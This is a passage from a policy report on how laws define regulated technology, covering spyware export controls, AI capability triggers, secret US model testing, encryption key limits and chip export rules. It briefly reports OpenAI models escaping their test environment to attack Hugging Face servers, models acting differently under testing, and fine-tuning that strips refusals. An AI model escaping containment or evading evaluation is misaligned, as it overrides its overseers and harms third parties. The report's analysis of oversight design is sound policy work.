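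In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the controls. The rule would have required exporters to get a license for every country except Canada. The department would generally have refused licenses for products that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. The department received almost 300 comments, mostly critical.

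The strongest objection concerned the control on technology. An American researcher who found a flaw in a German company's program and wrote code to demonstrate it could have needed a license to send the code privately to the company. The researcher could have published the same code for everyone, including criminals, without a license, because export rules exempt published information. A conversation with a foreign colleague in the same American office could also count as an export. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year, citing the complexity of the rules there.

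The department abandoned the proposal and went back to the other members for new wording. In December 2017 the members agreed that the technology controls would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, or to "cyber incident response", which means sharing information needed to deal with an attack. They also exempted certain software that only delivers authorized updates, and narrowed the control on operating tools to those for "command and control".

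The American rule finally came out in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022. It requires licenses for the controlled items but exempts most sales to most countries under an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception generally excludes government customers in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the system owner's permission.

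Almost eight years passed between the first definition of intrusion software and an American rule that security companies could accept. The description of what the software does hardly changed in that time. Nearly all the work went into exemptions for purposes and customers, as it did with laughing gas, where the court had to consider what the canisters were for.

The definition also did not determine who got the spyware. Exporters only needed a license, and Italy gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a general license for exports to many countries and revoked it in 2016. In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its own rule, the United States restricted exports to the Israeli spyware company NSO Group by naming it on a list.

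### What an effects-based definition needs

A drafter who defines something by its effect should state how large the effect must be and whether indirect effects count. One more sentence in the British act could have settled the question about poppers in 2016. The drafter should also say what evidence is enough, and check that somebody can lawfully and affordably produce it.

The effect of a new drug may be in doubt, whereas an investigator can run a program on a spare computer and watch what it does. The arguments over intrusion software were therefore mostly about purpose. AI rules that apply once a model can perform certain tasks face both problems, because a test may fail to reveal what the model can do, and a model that finds software flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers.

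Exemptions for legitimate uses belong in the first draft, and the people whose work they protect should help write them. The British act included a medicines exemption and a requirement of intent from the start, and the courts settled how the exemption applied to laughing gas within about a year and a half. The Wassenaar members did not initially exempt vulnerability disclosure, and researchers spent four years getting that exemption added.

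## Defining AI models by what they can do

A capability trigger applies a rule to an AI model once the model can perform certain tasks at a set level. It works like the test of effect in Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, so a developer cannot avoid it by choosing a new architecture or a cheaper way to train. The EU's AI Act and US Executive Order 14409 both use capability triggers. The EU has published its criteria and lets developers dispute the result, but the US government keeps its test secret and offers no formal appeal.

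### Choosing the tasks and the level

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 included a test of whether a model performed well at tasks that seriously threaten security. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes the order's three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

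The order set no score for any of them. To find out whether a model "substantially" helps a non-expert, a tester would have to compare how far novices get with and without the model, and somebody would then have to decide how big a difference is substantial. A drafter can instead specify a test and a passing score. The paper suggests such detail may belong in agency regulations, especially if it needs frequent updates.

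The required capability level can be fixed or relative. Biden's weapons example was fixed, since a model that helped novices build a weapon would meet it regardless of what other models could do. The EU uses a relative level, comparing each model with the most advanced ones. A relative level keeps the covered group small as the field improves, but a model can drop out of the group without becoming less dangerous. A fixed level continues to cover that model and every cheaper one that later matches its capabilities, so it could eventually cover far more than the frontier.

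Executive Order 14110 covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. That was sensible, because Qi and colleagues showed that cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Safeguards still matter, since a company that keeps its weights private and screens every request creates less risk than one that publishes its weights. The law can account for this in the duties it imposes once a model is covered.

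Someone also has to run the test. A developer knows its model best but may prefer a low score. A government tester has no such interest but needs skilled staff and access to the model. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### High-impact capabilities in the EU

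The AI Act calls for judging "high impact capabilities" with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. The act doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score, so most developers will look first at its presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the test, or after it learns that the model will. It may argue in the notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer could presumably argue that its model is much less capable than the leading models. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class.

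This right to rebut the presumption becomes more important as the frontier advances. A model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP could have been among the best in the world in 2024, but a similar one may be mediocre now. The presumption still covers it, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission need not excuse every developer of such a model.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider seven criteria:

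- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evidence of ability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The last two criteria measure impact rather than capability, because the Commission may designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the leading models even if its capability is not. This is sensible, since a flaw in a popular model affects more people. But the act does not specify how much each criterion counts, so a developer below the compute threshold would find it hard to predict whether its model will be designated.

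A developer with new and objective reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. By then, the developer may have replaced the model. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class, so competitors and customers can see which models it has included and which it has left out.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' hacking abilities. The process sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

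Hacking is the only ability the order mentions, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organizations that get models early to strengthen their defenses. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. White House adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

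Developers can decline to join the program but cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, has noted. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thought the NSA had made a mistake could not sue under it.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the level. It also warned that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when agencies set standards. The firm expected companies that stay out to face informal pressure.

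Events that same month gave developers a reason to cooperate. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), in which the nonprofit sues for the framework's release, describes a directive that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on June 12. Within ninety minutes, the directive led to the worldwide suspension of public access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department relied on an export-control power that, according to the complaint, no agency had previously used to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 returned first to a limited group of trusted partners, and the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The department did not need the new definition for any of this, but after the episode a company may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review.

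### What is known about the framework

The White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials presented the framework to a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement but could not scan or photograph the document.

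In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the meetings said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

If that account is accurate, the framework's definition differs from the order's. National security risks include far more than hacking, and whether a model is closed depends on how the developer distributes it, not on what it can do. A developer could apparently avoid coverage by publishing the weights, even though anyone could then run the model with its safeguards removed.

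Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies that they were considering adding open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, argued that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced open models from China because it relies on cooperation. This is a fair point about Chinese developers, but it does not explain why the framework leaves out American ones.

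| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities that count | General ability, compared with the most advanced models | Hacking; reportedly also other national security risks |
| Level | No fixed score; presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Classified |
| Who decides | The European Commission | The director of the NSA |
| Can the developer object? | Yes, when it notifies the Commission, and again six months after a designation | The order provides no procedure |
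| Are the covered models public? | The act requires a published list | The order requires no list |

### The lawsuit and the case for secrecy

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the legal authority for the program and the process for granting access to models. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold. It sued on September 1.

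In mid-September the government sent 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's index of those records, which lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31.

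The grounds the government cited for that document included the exemption for classified national security information. But a White House official had indicated in August that the framework was unclassified, while saying this was no reason to share it with everyone, according to Protect Democracy. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless only part of the document is classified or officials classified it later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by November 6.

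The index lists 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, that identify partners cleared for early access to "a covered model". The earliest is from June 25, so officials were treating at least one model as covered more than a month before they finished the framework.

The NSA has good reason to keep the test itself secret. If it published the questions, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would no longer mean much. Realistic hacking tests might also include unfixed flaws, or show foreign governments which attacks the agency worries about. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some secrecy about the benchmark may be unavoidable. The government also says it derived its list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists.

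These arguments do not justify hiding the procedure. Knowing how long the NSA takes to decide, or whom to contact about a mistake, does not help a developer cheat on a hacking test. Protect Democracy argues that secret rules prevent Congress from overseeing the program, courts from reviewing it, and excluded companies from learning why they were excluded. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones.

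The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centers with secure facilities, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers, and their staff could examine the benchmark without making it public. The government would still make the final decision. Their review would take more time and money, but it would address the risk of error better than publishing the benchmark, since few members of the public could check a hacking benchmark.

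The threshold is a harder case than the tests or the procedure. The NSA could describe it generally, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the individual tasks secret. Developers would then have some idea of whether their models met it. While participation remains voluntary, the lack of notice is mostly an inconvenience. If Congress attached penalties to the designation, companies would have a strong argument that the law hadn't given them fair warning.

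### How reliably tests measure ability

Completing a hacking task shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the tester may have given it poor tools, bad instructions or too little time. The result also depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. An attacker who can try again for a few dollars may need only one success, so a definition based on a single attempt could badly understate the danger.

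In 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, raised the best published score on a set of tests that involved exploiting memory errors in software from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum. It did this by giving models that were already available a debugger and other tools, room to reason and repeated attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues also raised their s1 model's score on a mathematics contest from 50 to 57 percent by making it think for longer, without changing its weights.

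Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports that the best AI system solved 4.4 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. If a legislature had started drafting a law in 2023 with a threshold of 50 percent, no models would have met it then, but perhaps several would have by the time of the vote. Once most new models score near the maximum, a benchmark can't distinguish frontier models from the rest.

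Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, shows how much a model's measured capability depends on the task chosen. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Breaking Defense had reported that models like Mythos can discover thousands of unknown flaws. Both reports can be true, because the number of flaws a model finds does not show how many an older model would have found with the same effort.

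A trigger based on exploiting flaws would have covered Mythos more clearly than one based on finding them. Executive Order 14110 referred to "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", so a lawyer could have argued that a model had to be exceptional at both. The argument might have failed, because the order gave the phrase only as an example of a dangerous ability. Using "or" instead of "and" would make it clear that either ability is enough.

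Models may also behave differently during testing. The EU's Code of Practice tries to limit this and other causes of low scores. It requires developers who sign it to use up-to-date methods of drawing out a model's abilities, which must at least match what a realistic attacker could do. This standard will last longer than a list of approved tools, but a regulator has to keep track of what attackers can do.

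Under Britain's drug law, prosecutors can reuse laboratory results across cases because batches of the same compound act much alike. By contrast, a test result for an AI model describes that model with particular tools on a particular date. But AI testers can observe a model's effects directly, by letting it attack a copy of a real network on isolated computers.

For both drugs and AI models, proving that something lacks an effect is much harder than proving that it has one. New Zealand's drug sellers had to prove that their products were low-risk, and none won approval. The EU's rebuttal process also puts the burden on the developer, but it should be more workable if the Commission accepts evidence that a model is less capable than its rivals. The developer could then submit comparative scores instead of trying to prove that no one could misuse the model.

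### Why testing comes late

Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. Developers can forecast them from smaller models, but the forecasts are uncertain. By the time a full test is possible, the developer has usually spent most of the model's budget and may already be using the model internally.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's complaint cites an independent investigation that found about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Officials reportedly prefer to start reviewing a model when it is nearly ready for release, which can be too late to prevent an accident like this.

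The usual reply is to use a training compute threshold to determine which developers must test their models. Developers then know before training whether they have to prepare, and the test results determine which further duties apply. This also makes a mistake in the threshold matter less. If it covers a harmless model, the developer pays for a set of tests and has no further duties.

California already does something similar for large frontier developers. The compute threshold brings them under the law, and they must then explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. But each company sets its own capability threshold, so two companies could treat equally capable models differently.

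A compute threshold misses dangerous models trained with little compute, for example by distillation. To cover them, a regulator needs the power to designate models below the threshold, as the European Commission can, and some way to learn that they exist. The EU relies partly on alerts from its scientific panel. That should work reasonably well for models that anyone can download or pay to use, but outside scientists have little chance of noticing a model that a company uses only internally.

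The law should require developers to test a model before giving it broad access to their own systems, and again before release. It should also require new tests when better tools become available, because these could raise the model's capabilities above the legal threshold without any further training.

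## Setting a number: encryption key lengths and computer speeds

A numerical threshold avoids most of the problems with testing. An exporter and an official who each count the bits in an encryption key will get the same answer. During the 1990s the US government used key length to decide which encryption products companies could sell abroad, and it limited computer exports by the number of operations a machine could do each second. Since 2022 it has set similar limits for AI chips. Juries did not have to interpret any of these limits. But computers kept getting faster, so a limit that was strict when officials chose it could be pointless a few years later.

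### The 40-bit limit

Someone who intercepts an encrypted message but doesn't have the key can try every possible key until one works. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 (2^16) times as many possible values, about 72 quadrillion.

For many years the State Department generally refused to let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. It made exceptions for banks and for foreign subsidiaries of American companies, some of which could use DES, the government's own 56-bit standard. Altman and McGlone explain in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that the department relied almost entirely on the NSA, whose job includes reading foreign messages. Since domestic use was unrestricted, export controls were the NSA's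 only effective way to limit what people used abroad.

The ideal key for this purpose was one that only the NSA could break. The 40-bit limit was therefore a proxy for the gap between the agency's computers and everyone else's.

### Breaking keys in public

In August 1995 one person used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at French research institutions to find a 40-bit key of the kind that protected web connections. The person who forwarded the announcement, *SSL challenge -- broken*, added that Wells Fargo had just started letting customers manage their accounts through the Netscape browser.

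In January 1997, RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking encryption keys of various lengths. A Berkeley graduate student won the 40-bit contest on the day it opened. *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997) announced that the search had taken under three and a half hours. About 250 idle university machines had tested 100 billion keys an hour, as Stewart (1997) noted in a reply, and had found the right one about a third of the way through. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would have taken 11 hours, and trying every 56-bit key would have taken 82 years. A 48-bit key took 13 days to break that February, according to *48-bit RC5 bites the dust* (Neumann, 1997).

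In October 1997, volunteers linked by the internet broke a 56-bit key after about 250 days. The New York Times (1997) observed that a key of this length was safe enough for a company announcing its earnings the next day, but not for the formula for Coca-Cola. The key length needed depends on how long the information must stay secret, and the export limit did not account for this.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 88 billion DES keys a second. In July 1998 it found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. EFF's *Cracking DES* gives the previous record as 39 days. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12.5 seconds. Six months later, the machine and a worldwide network of personal computers together cut the time to less than a day, according to EFF (1999).

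| Date | Key | Equipment | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | About 8 days | *SSL challenge -- broken* |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 idle machines | 3.5 hours | Goldberg |
| February 1997 | 48 bits | 3,500 computers | 312 hours | Neumann |
| October 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers' computers | About 250 days | The New York Times |
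| Early 1998 | 56 bits | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days | EFF |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours | EFF |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | Under 23 hours | EFF |

The EFF machine was more than 3,000 times as fast as Goldberg's network, which had run 18 months earlier. Ordinary computers had not improved nearly that much, but the EFF had designed chips that did nothing but test keys. An official who had set the limit by extrapolating from the speed of desktop computers would have badly underestimated how fast keys could be tested.

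Anyone legally allowed to use a longer key could easily do so. At the EFF machine's speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^20 years. The government therefore had no good middle length to choose, because hobbyists would soon be able to break any key short enough for the NSA to break, and a key long enough to resist them for decades would probably defeat the NSA too.

### How companies adapted

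Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and shipped an "international" edition with 40-bit keys. An Australian programmer then released Fortify, a free add-on that restored 128-bit encryption in the international edition.

Lotus found a compromise for the international edition of its Notes software in 1996. The program used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits with each message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The agency then had to guess only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search almost 17 million times as many keys. This gave the US government the advantage it wanted, but foreign customers had to accept that the NSA could read their mail.

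Other companies moved the work abroad, because code that foreigners wrote in their own country was not an American export. RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired two local programmers who had written a widely used free encryption library.

Most companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so the export limit also affected what Americans could buy. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a deliberate attempt by the Clinton administration to influence the domestic market.

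Critics of the export controls counted foreign encryption products. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, found 656 from 29 countries in 1997. Researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries in June 1999, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Officials replied that few people used the strong products. The surveys could not test that claim because they counted products, not users. But spies and terrorists were more likely than most people to seek out strong encryption. Altman and McGlone point out that under the State Department's rules, an American company needed a license even if anyone could get an equivalent program overseas.

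### The end of the limit

In December 1996 the government raised the limit to 56 bits, on condition that the manufacturer agreed to develop a "key recovery" system within two years. Key recovery means that a third party holds a spare key, which the police can obtain with legal authority. Products that already had it could use keys of any length. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that in 1998 the government dropped the condition for 56-bit products and required only a one-time review. The EFF broke a 56-bit key in the same year, so these products became easier to export at about the time they stopped being secure.

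In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption licensing, let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to any customer outside seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Other encryption products could go to most private customers. Both kinds of product still needed a technical review, and companies had to report some exports with keys longer than 64 bits. In October the department eased sales to the governments of 23 countries, including EU members. Bills to loosen the controls had by then cleared several congressional committees, and programmers were suing for the right to publish encryption code.

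While it lasted, the 40-bit limit kept strong encryption out of the standard software that most people abroad used, and most people never change their software's settings. Stender argued in *Too Many Secrets* (1998) that export restrictions were the best available means of protecting American intelligence gathering. That may have been true, but nobody outside the government can check, because the messages the NSA read are secret. The limit's harms are better documented, and some appeared much later.

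### FREAK and Logjam

In the 1990s engineers built the export limits into TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, and into its predecessor. When a browser connects to a website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. The list could include "export-grade" methods, which complied with American rules by using public keys of at most 512 bits. (Public keys have to be much longer than the keys described above because there are faster ways to attack them than trying every possible key.) A later version of TLS dropped these methods, but *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reports that mainstream software still supported them.

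Modern browsers no longer requested export-grade keys, but on March 3, 2015, researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK that could still expose users to them. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could change the browser's request so that the server sent a weak key, and bugs caused many browsers to accept it. The attacker could break the key in several hours and keep using it until the server made a new one, which typically happened only when it restarted.

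On the day of the announcement, 36.7 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade keys, as did 9.6 percent of secure servers at the million most popular addresses. These figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who scanned the internet daily. The figures cover servers that an attacker could have exploited, not actual attacks. According to Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), most of the servers seemed to belong to content delivery networks such as Akamai, which host copies of other companies' sites. Once those networks turned off the old methods, the 36.7 percent figure fell to 6.5 percent. A week after the announcement, the list of exposed sites still included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

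Logjam, which researchers disclosed that May, was a flaw in the protocol itself. A server signs the key material it sends, but the signature did not cover the server's choice of method. An attacker could therefore pass off an export-grade answer as a normal one. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the top million were vulnerable. Nearly all of these sites used one of the same two 512-bit numbers. After a week of computing on one of these numbers, the researchers needed only about a minute to break a connection that used it. The more common number had been in the Apache web server's code since 2005, five years after the government dropped the limit.

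*A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) blames the export regulations for weakening the protocol until it harmed people who used modern encryption. Software engineers share the blame, since they had 15 years to delete the old methods. But a legislature that makes companies build a weakness into a product should expect the weakness to outlast the law. AI statutes that only require reports do not carry this risk.

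### Computer speeds

The United States also restricted exports of powerful computers, which can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. From the early 1990s it measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how the limits changed. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export license, and in 1994 the government raised the limit to 1,500. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Exports to close allies needed no license, while exports to countries such as Cuba and North Korea were likely to be refused. Most disputes were about a middle group that included China, India, Pakistan and Russia.

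| Announced | Speed above which sales to China, Russia and similar countries needed a license |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years because ordinary machines kept reaching it. The 2002 limit matched the speed of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. By 2004 a new desktop could perform 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the 1996 limit for military buyers. Buyers could also link many small computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that rivaled a supercomputer. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese customers were doing this.

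Officials justified the increases mainly by saying that anyone could already buy such computers. GAO (1998) found that the study behind the 1996 increase lacked evidence for its claim that the machines could not be controlled. The agency later complained that the government had not explained which military uses it wanted to prevent at each speed. It was right to object, because wide availability does not show that a product is harmless. A 7,000-MTOPS computer was as useful to a weapons designer in 2002 as in 1996, and engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a machine of just 958 MTOPS. Wide availability is still a good reason to stop requiring licenses, because a license cannot keep a buyer from getting a product that is sold everywhere.

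The limits stopped some sales, but sometimes only temporarily. The United States refused several times to approve computers for Russian nuclear work, but a Russian weapons laboratory then obtained 16 IBM machines by evading the license rules. Russia moved them to a civilian computing center after two years of talks. In 1997, a Sun computer was found at a Chinese military institute after a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a license. It was returned to the United States.

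### The waiting period

Many members of Congress thought the limits were rising too fast. In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the middle group of countries. Officials then had ten days to object and insist on a license. The president could raise this level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days.

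The wait could be so long that a new level was outdated by the time it took effect. President Clinton reported on August 30, 2000, that the level should rise from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS. According to the Federal Register (2000), the increase would take effect six months later, on February 26, 2001. By then Congress had shortened the wait to 60 days, and Clinton had sent another report in January. *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*, a Commerce Department log of the changes, shows that the level rose again on March 20, to 85,000, after only 22 days at 28,000.

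### A new formula

In reports from 2000 and 2001, the GAO, the Defense Science Board and a Washington think tank recommended abandoning MTOPS. Its supporters answered that an imperfect measure everyone understood was better than none. The government kept MTOPS for five more years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes two flaws in MTOPS. The measure counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do quickly for video and sound, so it could overstate a machine's scientific power by a factor of two. It also rated a cluster of ordinary processors as equal to a vector supercomputer, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once and which the government considered more important to national security.

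The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on long (64-bit) numbers. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, a rough estimate of how the two kinds compare on real work. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second after weighting), so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion.

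The bureau had also considered measuring memory speed and the connections between processors, but it decided that every alternative would be hard to define or would force manufacturers to hand over more confidential data. The weights were a sensible compromise because they made the number a better proxy for military value while leaving it simple enough for an exporter to calculate. Computers kept improving, however, and by 2014 the limit had risen to 8 weighted teraflops.

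### Chips built to fit the rules

The US government has been tightening China's access to advanced chips since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In October 2022 it introduced a limit covering AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

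Officials included the connection speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a seller could avoid it by making a chip that missed one. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and its processing speed unchanged. It then made the H800, a similarly modified version of its next chip, the H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

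In October 2023 the government dropped connection speed from the test, so processing power alone brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a measure called performance density, which divides a chip's score by its area. Without this measure, a company could have sold more small chips, each scoring below 4,800, for customers to link together, as buyers had done with computers in the 1990s.

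Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just below the new rule's threshold of 2,400 for a chip of its density. It performs about 15 percent as many operations a second as the H100 but has faster memory, which helps a trained model answer questions quickly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 too, because of the chip's memory and connection speeds. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licenses.

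Nvidia broke no rule by designing these chips. A company that changes its product to stay under a limit is complying with it, and the limit fails only if the changed product still does what the government wanted to prevent. The A800 still did, because Nvidia cut its connection speed by a third but left its processing power unchanged. The H20 has about 85 percent less processing speed than the H100, which is a serious loss for anyone training a large model but less so for someone running one.

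### Choosing a number that holds

For any proposed threshold, a drafter can ask what a company would have to give up to get under it. Using a 40-bit key meant giving up nearly all of a product's security, so the limit effectively constrained customers who used what Netscape shipped. The limits on computer speed constrained buyers less, because they could link small machines together and lose little except convenience.

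The drafter should also record why the number was chosen. All three export limits changed repeatedly, and the people changing them had to decide whether products below a new limit were safe to sell or just impossible to keep from foreign buyers. If the law does not say which of these reasons justifies raising the limit, increases will tend to follow what is already on the market.

Export limits mostly erred by covering too much as they aged, because ordinary products came to exceed them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a training compute threshold may instead miss increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. Raising the threshold would make that error worse.

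## Setting a number for AI: training compute, cost and company size

Like MTOPS, training compute appeals to legislators because it is a quantity anyone can count. But the law must first specify which work to include in the total, and existing laws differ on this.

### Why lawmakers count compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, lists other advantages of training compute besides giving developers early notice. Nobody can train a large model without a great deal of compute, and an outsider can verify the total afterward. The threshold also spares universities and small companies, because training a model that reaches it costs millions of dollars.

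A large training run is also hard to hide. A run near 10^26 FLOP uses thousands of specialized chips for months, and the chip seller, the data center and the electricity company all have records.

Researchers can predict quite closely how a model's average error will fall as its training compute rises, but practical skills improve less predictably. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its 2020 language model, early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic. Scores jumped in later models, at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but often only a fully correct answer is useful. A legislature therefore can't predict the amount of compute at which a dangerous skill will appear. The article recommends using a compute threshold only as a first filter. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, advised a California working group to combine the threshold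 with exemptions, tiered duties and capability tests.

### A worked estimate

The Commission's formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, is the usual estimate of training compute. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, about two (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters.

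Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 14 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.4 × 10^13, or 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a little below California's threshold. If the model were a mixture of experts that used only 100 billion parameters for each token, the estimate would be ten times lower, which is below the EU's threshold too.

An inspector can check this against the hardware. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, 20,000 chips would need about 121 days and, at $2 an hour each, would cost about $117 million. If the developer's electricity records show that the chips ran for eight months, the parameter count or the token count is probably wrong, or the developer also used the chips for other work that may count toward the total.

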